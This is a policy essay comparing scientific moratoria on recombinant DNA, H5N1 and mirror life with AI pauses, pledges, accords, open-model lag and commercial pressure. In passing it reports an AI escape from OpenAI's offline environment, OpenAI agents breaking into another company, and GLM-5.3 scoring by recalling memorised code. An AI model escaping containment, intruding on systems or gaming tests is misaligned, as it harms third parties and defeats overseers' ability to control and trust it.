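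Two things helped the meeting reach agreement. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, promoted "biological containment", the use of bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. This gave researchers a way to resume their work. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described the lawsuits that scientists could face and suggested that even the secretary of labor might regulate them. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to unite.

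Only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the provisional statement the next day. Luck may have contributed to this outcome. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* suggests that Nils Jerne, an organiser who apparently missed the meeting because of illness, might have strengthened the opposition to any declaration had he attended.

In the final *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded that most experiments could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated risk, on a scale of four levels. They said scientists should still defer a few experiments, including those using DNA from highly dangerous organisms and those growing cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

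The day after the meeting, a new NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. NIH issued its full Guidelines in July 1976, adding three grades of biological containment to the P1 to P4 scale. At the middle grade, only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. NIH paid for the vast majority of this research, so it could enforce the rules by withholding money. Congress passed none of the laws proposed at the time, according to the National Library of Medicine, but the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted its own ordinance in 1977.

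NIH did not substantially relax its rules until the end of 1978, by which time the laboratory strain of *E. coli* looked very unlikely to become dangerous. Berg wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. The moratorium therefore can't be credited with averting a known disaster. Fredrickson thinks it is unfair to judge the scientists by hazards that never appeared, since they could not have known how the research would turn out. They did achieve a pause that people observed and a set of rules that replaced it almost at once.

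### What the organisers left off the agenda

The meeting did not discuss biological weapons, the ethics of altering human genes or the money companies might make. Berg defended this by saying that these matters were still far in the future and that three days were barely enough to cover laboratory safety.

Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, points out that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme involving members of its delegation at Asilomar. A discussion among molecular biologists would hardly have stopped that programme, but the participants went home believing that a new treaty had dealt with the problem.

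A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly sought a patent on a central gene-splicing technique. Cobb argues that if this had become public, the whole exercise would have looked like a way for scientists to get rich quickly.

The historian Susan Wright thinks the omissions were deliberate. In an email published in the newsletter of Biosafety Now, a campaign group she belongs to, she calls Asilomar a political event designed to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls. The 1974 letter fits her account, since its signatories had already asked NIH for guidelines, but the letter was public, so they weren't hiding the request. Her criticism of who took part is more persuasive. Science for the People, a group that included molecular biologists, sent the meeting an open letter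 asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Participants received copies but never formally discussed it.

The narrow agenda of the 1975 Asilomar conference made agreement easier. In February 2025, by contrast, 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to discuss five broad themes, from biological weapons to public involvement in biotechnology. They produced 27 statements, each of which needed the support of only about a tenth of the participants. Cobb reports that the organisers had wanted a discussion of gain-of-function research but got little.

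### The bird flu moratorium

The dispute over H5N1 influenza research began after the most controversial experiments were over. In 2011 Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, submitted their papers on the ferret experiments to *Science* and *Nature*. That December, NSABB recommended that the journals leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced in both journals that they would pause experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days to give governments time to consider the issue and themselves time to explain the benefits of the research.

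The limits on publication ended first. A WHO meeting in February favoured full publication, partly because nobody had a workable system for giving the details only to people who needed them. In March NSABB reviewed revised versions and reversed its position, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both were in print by the end of June. Publishing a method, unlike resuming an experiment, can't be undone, and Wain-Hobson, the critic of risky virology, complains that recipes for dangerous pathogens have been online ever since.

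The pause in research lasted a year instead of the planned 60 days. When researchers ended it in January 2013, they said that laboratories in countries without settled rules, including the United States, should keep waiting. HHS announced a review procedure for H5N1 proposals the following month. The wider debate about such experiments continued, and in October 2014, after the accidents at federal laboratories, the White House announced its own pause in funding.

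As far as anyone knows, researchers kept their promise to pause in 2012, as they had in 1974. Berg and his co-signatories had thought that the experiments might be too dangerous to do, but the influenza researchers thought that theirs were safe and valuable, and paused mainly because other people were alarmed. Their pause did not resolve the underlying disagreement. Kelle argues that the United States relied mainly on scientists to govern this research themselves until the controversy over the origin of COVID-19 brought in the president and Congress, who preferred legally binding rules.

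### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves, but living things generally use only one. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and so might the viruses and other predators that normally keep bacteria in check.

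In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should try to make a mirror organism without strong evidence that it would be safe. They thought making one was at least a decade away. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had worked towards a mirror cell before giving it up. She told Michigan Public (2025) that scientists in 1975 were talking about combining the properties of different organisms, which is "very different" from building something that doesn't exist in nature.

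The U.S. Government's July 2026 policy includes mirror life in the research it bars from federal funding, so the warning became a funding rule in about 19 months. NIH's interim rules came faster, seven months after Berg's letter, but mirror life was less urgent because nobody was close to making a mirror cell.

Deciding where researchers should stop is harder. Mirror versions of individual molecules could make useful drugs, so few people want to ban those. Wain-Hobson worries that stopping only one or two steps short of a living mirror cell would be a poor safeguard. The ban also covers only federally funded work. So far, researchers have sacrificed little by keeping the promise, because the goal they gave up was distant and had no customers.

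### AI principles, letters and pledges

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers to Asilomar in January 2017. They agreed on 23 principles, including that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety and that AI systems able to improve themselves should be under strict control. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was among those who signed.

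The biologists of 1974 named two types of experiment that a scientist could either do or not do, but the AI principles contained nothing so definite. By November 2026, Anthropic had told regulators that it had met its threshold for automated research, which is close to what the principle on self-improvement covers. That principle calls for strict control, but the signatories never defined the term, so nobody can say whether the company is following it.

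In March 2023, the same institute published a more specific open letter, calling on all AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It urged governments to impose a moratorium if developers would not pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading developer announced a pause, no government imposed one, and Musk launched his own AI company that year.

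The letter's organisers cited gain-of-function research as an example of a technology that society had paused, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis also present the letter as a successor to the moratorium on recombinant DNA research. They say that the Asilomar conference proposed that moratorium, but the conference ended it. This mistake obscures an important difference, which is that the scientists doing the experiments had already stopped by the time of the conference, while the campaigners in 2023 had to persuade companies that had not stopped and did not want to.

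In September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause work it controlled if its models became too capable for its safeguards. GovAI points out an escape clause in a footnote. At first, the clause let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. A year later, Anthropic broadened the clause to cover any competitor that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

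Anthropic removed the pledge on 24 February 2026 and is not known to have invoked it before then. One reason GovAI gives, which has little to do with competitors, is that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have been very expensive, so the pledge gave Anthropic an incentive to find that its models had not. GovAI compares keeping the pledge and falling behind, keeping it and using the escape clause, and dropping it openly while publishing more about the risks. It prefers the last, partly because it had never thought Anthropic would actually pause.

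That is a fair argument for honesty, but a company without a pledge can carry on without the public explanation that using an escape clause requires. Under the broadened clause, Anthropic said it would invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation if it lowered its safeguards. GovAI itself accepts that ignoring the pledge would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and doubts that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would have the same effect.

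### The letters and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked governments, rather than their own employers, to control the speed of development. This was realistic, since an engineer who stops work can be replaced within weeks, but it meant the letter itself did not slow development.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues tried to work out what pacing would involve. The government would first define when automated AI research was likely to pose severe risks. It would then give companies that passed that point incentives to move resources from their most dangerous research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing models. This proposal is closer to Berg's letter than to the 2023 letter because it targets only some work. Fist and colleagues are not certain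 that pacing would do more good than harm, but they think it will be impossible without preparation, including better technology for checking that developers who distrust each other are keeping an agreement.

Dario Amodei took up the idea on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to the first. Altman also agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Musk posted that "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI. But ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns without one.

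Since then, developers have mostly made progress on things that one company can do alone, such as giving evaluators access. The main result on coordination by late November was the three largest developers' plan for a common standards body. OpenAI also says it will work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support" and will advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, though it does not specify in its policy statement what would count as a reason to stop.

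Academics in Europe were unimpressed by Amodei's essay. Wain-Hobson quotes Matthias Kettemann of the University of Innsbruck, who wanted those calling for a global standards body to fund it. Philipp Hennig of the University of Tübingen was irritated that Amodei referred to findings outsiders can't see, and said that any large commercial kitchen in Germany has stricter oversight. The complaint about undisclosed findings is partly justified, because Berg's group published its reasons and named the experiments that worried it. An AI company has better grounds for secrecy, since its findings might help attackers, but readers then have to trust the company's account of the danger.

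OpenAI has stopped work several times. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by 19 August the company had put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards and rewrote its safety rules. It also paused some other reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September it halted frontier training again, after the escape from its offline environment, and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic similarly paused for more than a month to protect its model weights.

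These pauses are the closest AI developers have come to the biologists' moratorium. OpenAI identified particular work, stopped it and said what had to change before it restarted. But each pause applied to only one company, which decided for itself when the conditions were met, and the longest known pause lasted weeks.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The Associated Press headlined its report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". He said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton,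 the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The accord does not require anyone to slow down, and Trump vowed the day he signed it never to "stifle" AI.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who called for restraint | What they gave up | Who enforced it | How long it lasted | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Leading researchers | Two types of experiment | Nobody at first | 7 months | NIH rules |
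| H5N1, 2012 | Researchers doing the work | Some transmission experiments | Nobody | 12 months | Federal review |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Researchers, some of them in the field | A distant goal | Nobody at first | Continuing | Federal funding ban |
| AI principles, 2017 | Researchers and executives | Nothing specific | Nobody | No end date | No direct successor |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Mostly outsiders | Nothing | Nobody | Never began | No direct successor |
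| Anthropic's pledge, 2023 | The company | The option of continuing without adequate safeguards | The company | 29 months | Public reports and non-binding goals |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Employees | Nothing | Nobody | Never began | Policy proposals |
| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | The company | Weeks of training and one release | The company | Weeks | Stronger barriers and monitoring |
| White House accord, 2026 | The president and six companies | Some discretion over internal controls | Nobody with legal power | Continuing | Too early to say |

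Restraint seems to depend more on whether the people who call for it control the work than on how small the field is. People often explain Asilomar's success by the small size of the field, since Berg could fit the leading laboratories into a chapel. The H5N1 field was also small enough for 39 researchers to pause the work. But frontier AI has only about five developers, so size can't be the main obstacle there. The signatories of 1974 and 2012 controlled the work in question, as did OpenAI's managers. Most of the 30,000 people who signed the 2023 letter did not, and they achieved less than the 39 researchers had. Control is not enough by itself, because Anthropic had it and still withdrew its pledge.

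How clear the hazard was does not explain much about when researchers held back, either. The danger in 1974 was speculative and turned out to be slight. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, yet the researchers who paused their work on it were much less willing than those in 1974 to accept that the work was dangerous. In AI, the 2023 letter concerned possible future harm and stopped nothing, whereas OpenAI paused after its AI agents had broken into another company. This suggests that a real incident can make a company stop its own work, though so far it has not made competitors stop theirs.

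The two remaining explanations are that a funder was ready to turn restraint into rules and that little money was at stake. Both fit the biological cases well. NIH adopted the Asilomar statement within a day, and Berg and colleagues noted in 1975 that the new techniques had no practical application yet. In 2004, Berg doubted that the same approach would work for disputes with strong economic interests. Wain-Hobson quotes a figure of $16.8 billion for Anthropic's revenue in the three months to the end of September 2026.

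The two explanations, a powerful public funder and little revenue, are almost impossible to separate. Every biological case had both, while the AI cases since 2023 have had large or fast-growing revenue and no such funder. Separating them would require a profitable field with a funder of that kind, or an unprofitable field without one. The 2017 AI principles come closest to the second, since there was much less money in AI then and no funder to enforce them, but they contained nothing that a company would have had to refuse. Mirror life went 19 months without a federal rule, but nobody could have made a mirror cell in that time.

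OpenAI's pauses show that a company with high revenue may still choose restraint that costs it money. A company can accept a few weeks' delay if it expects to catch up, and it may lose more from another break-in than from the delay. Neither reason would support a year-long pause like the influenza researchers'.

The outcome may also depend on whether people know what would let them resume. Brenner's weakened bacteria gave biologists a practical way to resume before the Asilomar meeting ended. OpenAI likewise had network barriers to repair. The 2023 letter proposed using the six months to write shared safety protocols, but nobody knew which protocols would make a more powerful model safe. Companies may have refused to pause for other reasons, but if they had paused, they would have had no obvious way to know when to restart.

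### Did they police themselves to keep regulators out?

The evidence that scientists restrain themselves to avoid outside regulation is strongest for Asilomar, the case that people admire most. Cobb says that the scientists there accepted controls because they feared that federal regulation would be harsher, and Fredrickson's account of the evening when lawyers spoke to the meeting supports him. Berg wrote approvingly that the participants had an interest in not leaving the rules to others, and that restrictive national legislation was avoided. The influenza researchers also wanted time to defend their work before governments decided its future.

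A rule adopted for selfish reasons can still be useful. Scientists who feared Congress agreed to defer experiments and accepted containment that many of them thought excessive. But their motive affected which questions they asked. People who want to keep control of their research have good reason to discuss air filters and little reason to discuss patents or whether outsiders should have a vote.

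Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that this kind of self-regulation protects scientists' independence for a while but eventually creates distrust. The backlash against gain-of-function research is consistent with that argument, but it is weak evidence because the pandemic would probably have caused a backlash whatever had happened at Asilomar. The public also accepted recombinant DNA fairly quickly once medicines such as engineered insulin arrived.

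The charge that self-restraint is a way to avoid regulation fits some cases in AI better than others. The White House accord lets companies show that they have controls without giving anyone the power to enforce them, which would suit a company hoping to avoid regulation. But the government also wanted a voluntary arrangement, so the companies did not have to talk it out of anything stricter. The charge does not apply to the employees behind "Pacing the Frontier", who were asking for government action. Fist and colleagues do share one motive with the scientists of 1975, since they want careful policy now partly to prevent a political backlash that could bring broad bans on new data centres.

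OpenAI has supported measures on outside audits in Illinois and California, although it would prefer a national standard, which Congress has not passed. This support counts against the charge that the company only wants to keep regulators out, since a company with that aim would oppose laws that made its own promises legally binding.

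## How easily a pathogen experiment or an AI model can be repeated

When one laboratory or company holds back a piece of work, the benefit may last only until somebody else does it. How long that takes depends on whether others can repeat the work, by doing their own experiment or training their own model, and whether they can copy the product, by growing more of a virus or duplicating a file of model weights. People often use the word "replicability" for both without distinguishing them.

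How easily a project can be repeated can depend on whether someone has the finished product or only the method. Someone with a live sample of an altered virus and a suitable laboratory can grow more of it without knowing how its makers altered it, while someone with only the published method has to make it again. Similarly, model weights can be copied by downloading them, but training an equivalent model takes thousands of chips. A rule that blocks copying may do nothing to stop someone from recreating the virus or model, and vice versa.

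### Repeating a pathogen experiment

Repeating a virus experiment requires materials, a laboratory and people with practical skill. Kaelber, writing in War on the Rocks, puts the number of workers with the relevant skills in the tens of thousands. Many pharmaceutical, teaching and diagnostic laboratories have the equipment, though some viruses are much harder to work with than others. Machines cannot yet replace the technicians, and Kaelber expects automated laboratories to become more common only in the 2030s.

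AI is making other parts of the work easier. In the related task of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, about one design in 1,000 worked in 2022 and about half did in 2025. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models outperform experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory problems. But the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial gained no clear benefit from using models.

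Suppliers of synthetic DNA are the clearest checkpoint. Most of what a virologist buys is also routinely used in medicine and industry, so an inspector could learn little from the invoices, but the sequence in a DNA order can point to a particular type of virus. Suppliers that screen their orders compare each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is.

In 2024 the White House published a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 an executive order directed officials to revise or replace it. Like other rules tied to federal funding, such a requirement doesn't cover privately funded buyers. Kaelber describes an open letter calling for legislation on screening and record-keeping, whose signatories include former heads of US military departments and chief executives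 of the largest AI companies.

Screening depends on resemblance to something already known, so new AI designs could weaken it. However, when a Stanford team used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, only designs at least 92% identical to an existing virus worked. If the same holds for more dangerous viruses, suppliers should still be able to recognise working designs for some time. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA, so Kaelber suggests export controls on these machines if governments fail to set up screening.

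Screening also doesn't stop someone from growing a stolen sample, because they don't need to order DNA. RAND (2026) recommends nine layers of protection because people may get around any single layer.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In AI, the best evidence on repetition comes from open-weight models, because once one of them matches a closed model, anyone can copy the ability. Researchers usually take an open model's test score and find out how much earlier a closed model first scored as high. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this with an index that combines many tests. AISI measured skill at cyberattacks in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests both general ability and cyberattacks, most recently in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which examines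 a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Two further estimates come from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

| Source | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
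| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyberattacks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

The lag is much shorter than it was for GPT-4, which an open model took more than a year to match, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* It is less clear whether the lag is still shrinking. AISI's estimate for cyberattacks was between six and ten months through most of 2025 and then fell. The general estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

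Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro was about two months behind by DeepSeek's own figures. CAISI estimated eight months, using tests it had chosen in advance, some of them unpublished. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate for that model.

Memorized training data can also make a score misleading. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so memorization could make the lag look either shorter or longer than it is.

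The tests may also make open models look weaker than they are. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from them, and it gave every model the same amount of text to work with, regardless of cost. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with a closed model.

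None of these figures measures dangerous use. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders trying to stop the attack, and a cyberattack score doesn't measure whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

### Cheaper training and copied answers

Later developers can catch up partly because training becomes more efficient. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. At the rates in that interval, matching a model's performance a year later would take 19% to 55% of the original computing power.

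Recent comparisons between companies suggest larger savings. These pairs of models have similar scores on Epoch AI's index:

| Closed model | Open model | Time between releases | How many times more computing the closed model used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 3 months | 8 |
| GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 | Under 6 months | 11 |
| Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5 | Under 7 months | 86 |

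These ratios reflect more than progress in training methods. Epoch AI calls its computing figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and some companies use more computing power than they need. Later developers also avoid many failed experiments once they know what works.

A developer may not need to start from random weights. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2 and attributes all the improvement to further training, mainly reinforcement learning, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, CAISI reports, so a company does not have to be among the richest to follow the leading developers.

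Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is easier than repeating the original work but stops short of copying the model itself. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a much smaller model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The small model scored 72.6% on a mathematics contest, against 79.8% for R1. The same small model scored only 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead.

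That is strong evidence that a model can gain an ability from another model's answers, but DeepSeek owned both models and could use R1's full written reasoning. Developers of closed models usually hide their models' reasoning, which helps explain the attempts to extract it in the campaign OpenAI described in October.

Distillation may work less well for abilities that a company blocks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 software-attack tasks, while the leading closed models averaged 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap. This is plausible because a model that refuses to write attacks leaves few examples to learn from. It remains a guess, though, because nobody appears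 to have published a controlled measurement of how well distillation transfers dangerous skills.

### If one developer withholds an ability

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 January, finds that it can do something dangerous that no earlier model could, and keeps it private. The published lags between closed and open-weight models start from the closed model's release, so an estimate of when an open-weight model might have the same ability has to add the time the developer would normally have used the model internally first. The estimate should also allow for other developers having no answers from the private model to train on.

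| Assumption | Fast case | Middle case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual internal use before release | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months |
| Lag behind released closed models | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| Extra delay without answers to copy | None | 1 month | 4 months |
| Total | 5 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| Open model arrives | June | October | April of the next year |

The middle row has the best evidence, and the other two rows are guesses. The extra delay also disappears if another closed developer releases a similar model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected defenders. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in cyberattack ability it has seen.

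Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Z.ai planned to hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reported that in Anthropic's tests on flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On that test, an open model had therefore nearly caught up about four to five months after Mythos Preview was announced.

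Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had chosen to limit access to its own model, so outside measurements deserve more weight. Barry's broader set of tests gives a somewhat longer lag of six to seven months. The results for Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August suggest that open models can advance in jumps, so a developer that plans around an average lag could have much less time than it expects.

A head start of a few months can still be valuable. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But people also have to install the repairs. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks for about $1,000 each from Firefox repairs that were public but had not yet reached users. Software companies may therefore need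 to deliver repairs sooner after publishing them.

### The first training run is hard to hide

Training a frontier AI model is hard, even if copying one is fast. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 computing operations. One of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a 90-day run of that size would need about 160,000 of them. With cooling and other equipment, they would use more than 200 megawatts of electricity. Few organisations could build such a site, and it would be hard to do so unnoticed.

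A dangerous virus experiment can take place in one room of an existing building, perhaps in a private laboratory that regulators do not know about. A government would therefore find it easier to inspect every organisation capable of the first step in AI than in pathogen research.

This advantage shrinks quickly once other developers start to follow. By the same calculation, Kimi K2.5 needed about 1,900 chips for 90 days. Leaving out staff and failed experiments, that costs about $8 million at $2 per chip per hour, compared with about $700 million for Grok 4. Many companies could rent 1,900 chips without attracting attention.

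Legal thresholds based on computing have the same weakness. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, from 2023, is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations and that Kimi K2.5 is below it. Kimi K2.5 nevertheless scores 22 points higher on the index. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but only after somebody notices the model.

Overseeing AI through its use of computing power works even less well for models that design proteins or viruses. Kaelber points out that developers built these specialised tools with a fraction of the resources behind the leading language models. Bloomfield and colleagues favour controls on newly created pathogen data partly because computing and programming skill are so widely available.

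### Which devices survive fast copying

Oversight lasts longer when it applies each time someone repeats the work. A DNA supplier can check the hundredth order for a dangerous sequence as easily as the first. A safeguard that relies on one organisation withholding something loses much of its value once another organisation has it too.

| Device | In pathogen research | In frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
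| Review before work begins | Survives if every laboratory needs its own review | Works for the largest runs, but can miss cheaper repetitions |
| Containment | Protects until somebody else makes the organism | Delays the spread of an ability, perhaps by months |
| Registers of who holds what | Work while samples stay in known laboratories | Work for large computing sites, but not for downloaded weights |
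| Checks on purchases | DNA screening applies to each new order | Chip controls can slow large runs, but not small ones or copying |
| Conditions on users | Work while laboratories control who receives samples | Fail once an open model has the same ability |
| Stop rules and incident reports | Survive in every laboratory they cover | Survive at developers, but not for private copies |

Review before release most needs to include open-weight developers because, unlike closed developers, they cannot withdraw a model afterwards. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyberattack risk reportedly leaves them out, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. American reviewers would have little power over foreign developers such as Z.ai, so they would also need to test foreign models soon after release, as CAISI does.

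A follower can also reproduce an ability without the original developer's restrictions. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models it tested. Filters on a closed model are still worth having because they deny help to people who would use that model today. But as open models improve, filters become less important for preventing biological misuse and DNA screening becomes more important, because someone who gets advice from an unrestricted model may still have to order from a supplier who can refuse.

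## How commercial scale changes oversight

An AI developer that waits for reviewers may lose customers as well as its technical lead, and it must keep paying for computing while it waits. If these pressures are strong enough, procedures designed for university laboratories may not work in the AI industry. The strength of the pressures became easier to examine in autumn 2026, when Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public.

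### Four virus projects and one AI company

HHS's review group considered only four pathogen projects between 2018 and 2024. GAO does not give their budgets, but if each was worth $10 million, a generous figure for a research grant, the four together were worth $40 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about $40 million every five hours.

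Most of the figures below come from press accounts of Anthropic's Form S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before a share sale. The full-year accounts in an S-1 must be audited, but those for the months since need not be. The annual revenue and computing costs are from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, the customer count is from Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, and the valuation is from Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

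| Anthropic | Amount | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2023 | $41 million | Annual accounts, audited |
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts, audited |
| Revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | Part-year, probably unaudited |
| Computing and infrastructure costs, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | Part-year, probably unaudited |
| Customers paying at least $100,000 a year | More than 11,900 | The company's own count |
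| Commitments to buy and lease, mostly computing | About $895 billion | The company's own figure |
| Value shortly before the share sale | About $1.5 trillion | Unnamed investors |

*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. The net loss is a poor measure of how the business performed, because $72.4 billion of it was a paper charge that arose when the company's value went up. The loss from operations was $693 million.

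### What a 90-day wait would cost

The July 2026 pathogen policy gives reviewers 90 days where practicable. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and followed it with Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 by late July, about one every eight weeks. Reviewers who took 90 days over each model would still have been reviewing it when its successor was ready. Some of these models were fairly modest updates, though, so a rule that covered only large advances would apply less often.

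A 90-day review would delay each release but would not necessarily reduce how often releases happen. If reviewers could work on two models at once, customers would still get a new one every eight weeks. The company would stay three months behind any rival that didn't wait. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have recently trailed closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's index, so a company that waited alone could also lose much of its lead over them.

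Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 20%. At the company's third-quarter revenue rate, delaying the release by 90 days would cost it about $3.3 billion. Virologists also race one another to publish, but the stakes are far smaller. A virologist who comes second loses credit and perhaps a grant.

Some evidence suggests that customers respond quickly to a model's quality. Anthropic's revenue grew about 145% between the first and second quarters of 2026, but only 47% between the second and third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of the recent Opus models and partly to OpenAI's impressive Astra. Astra came out less than four weeks before the quarter ended, so it can't explain much of the slowdown. Mowshowitz also notes that some people blame the season.

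Anthropic's costs are also hard to cut during a delay. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that many of the company's computing contracts cannot be canceled or require payment even for unused capacity. Most of its revenue, however, comes from businesses that pay according to use. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned investors that slower growth could leave it short of cash and make it more likely to default.

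But Anthropic could afford to wait. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due within 12 months. Even with no revenue, it could pay those and have $62 billion left for wages and other costs. The share sale then brought it about $79 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The main deterrent to waiting is therefore the risk of falling behind competitors, which a rule that made them all wait would mostly remove.

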